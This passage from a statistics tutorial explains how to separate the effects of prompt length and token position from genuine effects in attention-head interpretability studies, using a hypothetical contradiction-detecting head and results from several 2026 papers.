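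An even head is also a useful baseline for claims about distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that part of the decline it measured in attention to more distant tokens is due to softmax arithmetic. In a 100-token text, an even head gives an average weight of 0.042 to the token one place back and 0.014 to the token 50 places back. The head has no preference for nearby tokens. The average falls because only later queries can attend 50 places back, and they spread their attention over more keys.

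### Matching and stratification

Suppose the researcher gathers new prompts with overlapping lengths. Of the contradictory prompts, 80% have 120 tokens and 20% have 60, while the consistent prompts have the opposite proportions. Stratification divides the prompts into length bands, takes the difference between conditions within each band, and averages the differences:

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar{H}_{\text{contradictory},\,b} - \bar{H}_{\text{consistent},\,b}\big).$$

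Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy in band $b$, and the weights $w_b$ sum to 1. Because both conditions get the same weights, a difference in how often each length occurs can't affect the result.

The table adds a second head, which does respond to contradictions. It spreads its attention evenly over consistent prompts, but in contradictory ones it gives a conflicting word a pre-softmax score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. Each figure is the entropy on contradictory prompts minus the entropy on consistent ones, in nats.

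| Head | All prompts together | 60 tokens | 120 tokens | Stratified, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Responds to contradiction | −0.55 | −1.28 | −0.89 | −1.09 |

The even head's gap disappears, but the second head's gap roughly doubles. Contradictions lower the second head's entropy while longer prompts raise it, so the two effects partly cancel in the combined data. In the original prompts, where length and condition always varied together, its gap would have been only −0.20 nats, and the researcher might have overlooked it. The gap is also smaller at 120 tokens than at 60 because of softmax dilution, so a single average would not show how it changes with length.

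Researchers can use matching, which pairs each contradictory prompt with a consistent one of the same length, and analyze the differences within pairs. Alternatively, they can use reweighting, which counts some prompts more heavily so that both groups have the same length distribution.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, show how much stratifying by length can change a result. They tested 46 uncertainty measures, including on a set of responses in which people had marked statements that the source text didn't support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count predicted which responses contained one with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any uncertainty measure for that model. Within fifths, however, the AUROC for token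 count averaged only 0.54 to 0.57.

The best uncertainty measure for that model used attention weights and had an overall AUROC of 0.69. Within each fifth of responses by length, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and tended to be higher for longer responses. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the measure works at a given length. Length may also affect the figures for each fifth, since responses in the same fifth still differ in length.

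Other detectors pass a check for length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a detector for details that an AI agent makes up when it uses a software tool, such as a flight date the user never gave. They divided the outputs into four bands by number of characters. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every band, so differences in length between the bands can't explain the detector's performance.

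The longest band is wide, running from 174 to 854 characters, so they also looked at the longest tenth of outputs separately. The AUROC there was 0.865, but the estimate comes from only 31 examples and has a standard deviation of 0.080 across bootstrap resamples. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to the maximum of 1. The detector may be worse on very long outputs, or the lower figure may be due to chance.

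### Partial correlation

Partial correlation adjusts for a third variable without dividing the data into bands. It removes the straight-line trend with $z$ from both $x$ and $y$, then correlates what remains:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} .$$

In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) checked whether answer length was related to a confidence measure based on the model's probabilities for the first meaningful token of its answer. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence had a correlation of −0.16 with answer length. Wrong answers tended to be longer and less confident, which could produce a negative correlation even if length had no effect on confidence. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation was −0.02.

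The formula shows how this can happen. If correctness had correlations of 0.60 with confidence and −0.24 with length (invented figures), their product would be −0.144, nearly all of the −0.16. On a second set of questions, the correlation weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some relationship with length remained among answers that were equally correct.

The choice of control variable depends on the question. Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness to find out whether confidence tracks length. To find out whether confidence predicts correctness better than length alone does, a researcher would control for length. With the same invented figures, controlling for length would lower the correlation between confidence and correctness only from 0.60 to 0.59.

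Even within one study, some correlations persist after adjustment for a confound and others don't. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined models trained on gene activity, where attention between two genes might reflect only that they are active in the same cells. Controlling for shared activity hardly changed the correlation between attention and one database of gene relationships, which fell from 0.363 to 0.353. For another database, the adjusted correlation was 0.015 and not significant.

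Partial correlation can miss curved relationships. In the example with prompts of 30, 120 and 210 tokens, condition and length are uncorrelated, so a straight-line adjustment does not remove the 0.41-nat gap. Adjusting for the logarithm of length would remove the gap for the even head. For a real head, whose curve is unknown, comparing prompts within narrow length bands or fitting a flexible curve is safer.

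The same caution applies to position. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning models that write longer responses when they start with "Okay" than with "First". The study measured how strongly each later prediction depended on this first word. Within responses, this sensitivity had an average correlation of 0.32 to 0.40 with attention to the first word, and 0.25 to 0.38 after linear trends with position were removed. A linear trend with position therefore explains little of the relationship, but a curved trend could explain more, since the most sensitive predictions were more common early in the response.

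### When the groups barely overlap

In the original contradiction data, length and condition are perfectly correlated, so the numerator and denominator of the partial correlation are both zero. No other statistical adjustment can separate the two variables.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, came close to this situation when comparing a model's internal vectors for mathematics problems and factual questions. Length alone separated the first two datasets with an AUROC of 0.994, and only 20 examples remained after pairing those of nearly equal length. Adding two more datasets and matching within bands ten tokens wide gave 400 examples, but length still separated mathematics problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 0.66, perhaps because it could vary within a band.

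Nabi's internal vectors separated the 400 matched examples perfectly, but a classifier that used only vocabulary reached 0.991. Even with length matched, then, the vectors could reflect differences in wording as easily as a difference between reasoning and recall.

Restricting the data to a range that both groups share is often the best option, as long as the conclusion is limited to that range. The study of rare words used only two-token words because that length left plenty of words in every category. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* repeated its analysis of raw entropy on only the first 512 tokens of each response. High-entropy tokens still attended somewhat farther back than low-entropy ones, but the difference was much smaller, which suggests that position and context length had produced part of the original difference.

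Any restriction also changes which examples remain. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* scored a fixed window of 12 tokens in every response, and the correlation between the heads' bias and length scores weakened from −0.959 to −0.712. The loss of examples accounted for 0.237 of the change and the window itself for only 0.011. Repeating the original analysis on the remaining examples is a simple way to separate the two, and it avoids mistaking the effect of lost examples for the removal of a length effect.

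Smaller samples give less precise estimates. Going from 200 prompts per condition to 20 makes a confidence interval about three times as wide. An effect that loses statistical significance after matching may be just as large as before, so the size of the estimate matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

### Confounder or mediator

Whether to control for length depends on why the lengths differ. If the researcher took the contradictory prompts from long news articles and the consistent ones from short captions, the source determined both the condition and the length. Length is then a confounder, and controlling for it removes a misleading difference.

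But a contradiction may also require extra words, because the text has to make a second, conflicting statement. Length is then a mediator, meaning that the contradiction affects the head partly by making the text longer. Controlling for length removes this real part of the effect.

Both can happen at once. Suppose the conflicting statement takes 20 tokens, and the other 40 extra tokens come from the longer articles. The even head's 0.69-nat gap then divides into two parts:

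$$\log\frac{120}{60} = \log\frac{80}{60} + \log\frac{120}{80} = 0.29 + 0.41 .$$

(The rounded parts add up to 0.70.) The first part is the effect of adding the contradiction to a 60-token prompt, and the second is confounding. The 0.29 nats is the right figure to report for how the head's entropy changes when a contradiction is added to a text. Calling the head a "contradiction detector" is a different claim, that it responds to the conflict itself. That claim needs a comparison at equal length, because the even head would respond in the same way to any 20 extra tokens.

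If a contradictory prompt has a second statement of 20 tokens, a consistent prompt needs 20 tokens of other text to match its length. Selecting unusually wordy consistent prompts could introduce a difference in style. A better comparison adds a second statement of the same form and length that does not contradict the first, such as the opening time of a different business.

### Changing length and position directly

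New prompts can separate variables that existing ones don't. The researcher could start with three versions that differ in one or two words:

| First statement | Second statement | Contradictory? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop opens at nine | The shop opens at ten | Yes |
| The shop opens at nine | The bank opens at ten | No |
| The shop opens at nine | The shop opens at nine | No |

Two consistent versions are necessary because a head might respond to repeated words. In the top row, which is the contradictory version, the second statement repeats "shop" but not the time. In the middle row it repeats neither the business nor the time, and in the bottom row it repeats both. If a head counts these repetitions, its response to the contradictory version would fall between its responses to the two consistent ones, whereas a head that detects contradictions should respond to both consistent versions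 alike.

The researcher then uses visible neutral filler to make 60-token and 120-token copies of each version. The filler goes either before both statements or between them, as in the insertion test for fixed-offset heads. If the effect of contradiction is −0.89 nats with 60 tokens of filler before the statements and zero with the same filler between them, the head's response depends on the distance between the statements. The test should cover a wide range of distances, for the same reason that induction tests need variable repeat lengths.

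*RoutePrism* (2026) used this kind of control to study whether the way an AI agent builds its memory changes its later answers. It added neutral padding to the memory until both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, and the answers still differed. A smaller experiment also added a shared beginning and ending so that the question started at the same token. The difference in answers remained, but the evidence that accuracy changed was less stable.

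Testing several lengths shows whether a pattern is specific to one of them, but it doesn't rule out a positional explanation. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) gave four models sequences of 20, 40 and 60 letters and measured attention from the final token in a fixed set of heads. At every length, attention concentrated on the first and last letters. That pattern could still depend entirely on position. Moving the same letters to the middle of the sequence would test this.

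Extra text can also help or harm a model regardless of what the text contains. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter model keep a running count over hundreds of steps, with irrelevant text before each step. An exact reminder of the current count worked better than neutral text of the same length, so the added length alone can't explain the reminder's benefit.

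### Causal tests with matched heads and positions

The second head in the example passes all the checks so far, but the model might not use it. To find out, the researcher asks the model whether each prompt contains a contradiction and then ablates the head. The comparison heads should come from the same layer and have similar entropy and distance profiles, and the ablations should affect the same tokens in prompts of equal length.

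Suppose ablating the head lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on contradictory prompts and by 3 on consistent ones, while ablating a comparison head lowers both by 2. The head's excess effect on contradictory prompts is then (15 − 3) − (2 − 2), or 12 points. Ablating more comparison heads would show how often a gap that large occurs by chance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* makes a similar adjustment by subtracting the average accuracy after removing random heads. Patching from a contradictory prompt into a consistent one would also need the transfer controls that Quirke used.

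Liu and colleagues tested positions rather than individual heads. They blocked attention to the first word of the response, but only from positions where predictions were most sensitive to it. This reduced the difference in length between responses starting with "Okay" and "First" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it from every third position had a smaller effect in all six combinations of model and dataset, even though this changed more positions.

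The number of blocked positions therefore can't explain the result, but their location might. The sensitive positions were more common early in the response, while the comparison set, every third position, was spread evenly. Blocking less sensitive positions in the same parts of the response would be a closer match. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* acknowledges a similar mismatch in one of its own experiments. The main conditions inserted tokens at boundaries in the text and the control inserted them at random positions, so the results partly reflect where the tokens were inserted.

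Even a causal test that controls for position can be misinterpreted. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed the early or late layers of several models and measured accuracy on mathematics solutions and encyclopedia articles. The damage from disturbing early layers, relative to late ones, was greater on mathematics than on the articles. This would usually suggest that early layers specialize in mathematics.

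The real cause was whitespace among the tokens that the models had to predict. In Qwen2.5-7B, whitespace made up 8.1% of the scored tokens in the mathematics solutions, compared with 2.5% in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made the three main models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the mathematics solutions, whatever the correct token was. This raised accuracy on whitespace from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95, which made the late layers seem less important for mathematics. Excluding whitespace reversed the sign of the overall effect in all three models.

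Position checks would not have revealed this, because the whitespace effect was positive in every quarter of the text and stayed positive when Li and colleagues reweighted the mathematics data to match the positions of whitespace in the articles. A study of the contradiction head would similarly need to check whether the head's effect comes from a few kinds of token, such as numbers or "not".

### Nonsignificant results and what to report

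Suppose the researcher retests the original head on 40 matched pairs, and the average difference in entropy is 0.02 nats. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.21. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of about 0.2 nats in either direction, so they don't show that the two conditions are equivalent.

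An equivalence test requires the researcher to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If the limit is 0.10 nats, about a seventh of the original gap, the researcher tests whether the difference is reliably above −0.10 and reliably below 0.10. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. With 40 pairs, the interval is −0.14 to 0.18, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 pairs and the same average and standard deviation, it is −0.03 to 0.07, which supports equivalence.

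Serval applies this reasoning to the effect of the irrelevant text. The text made the running count fail in all 20 runs, but had no clear effect on another part of the task, rewriting a code in capitals and adding two numbers. The error rate on that part was 0.96 times the rate without the text, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.6, so Serval doesn't claim that this part was unaffected. An analysis of revised scores used an upper limit of 2 as its decision rule, but that limit was set after the original data had been seen, which makes it less convincing than one chosen beforehand.

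Matched designs also need paired tests. In another experiment, Serval had planned a test for independent groups even though both conditions used the same random seeds, and reported this as a design error alongside the correct paired test. Pairs of contradictory and consistent prompts are also matched, so they need a paired test too.

Researchers should report the token counts in each condition, the tokenizer they used, the position of the measured token, and the number of keys that token can attend to. They should give the head's score before and after each control, for the same examples, with confidence intervals and the number of examples lost. They should also report how many heads they searched, whether the final tests used new data, and how the comparison heads were similar to the target. If they claim that length has no effect, they should give the equivalence limit and say when they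 chose it.

Researchers might then be able to give the second head a more specific label than "contradiction detector". For example, they could report that the head attends more narrowly when a text gives two opening times for the same shop than when it gives one time for each of two businesses, and that this difference holds in both 60-token and 120-token prompts.
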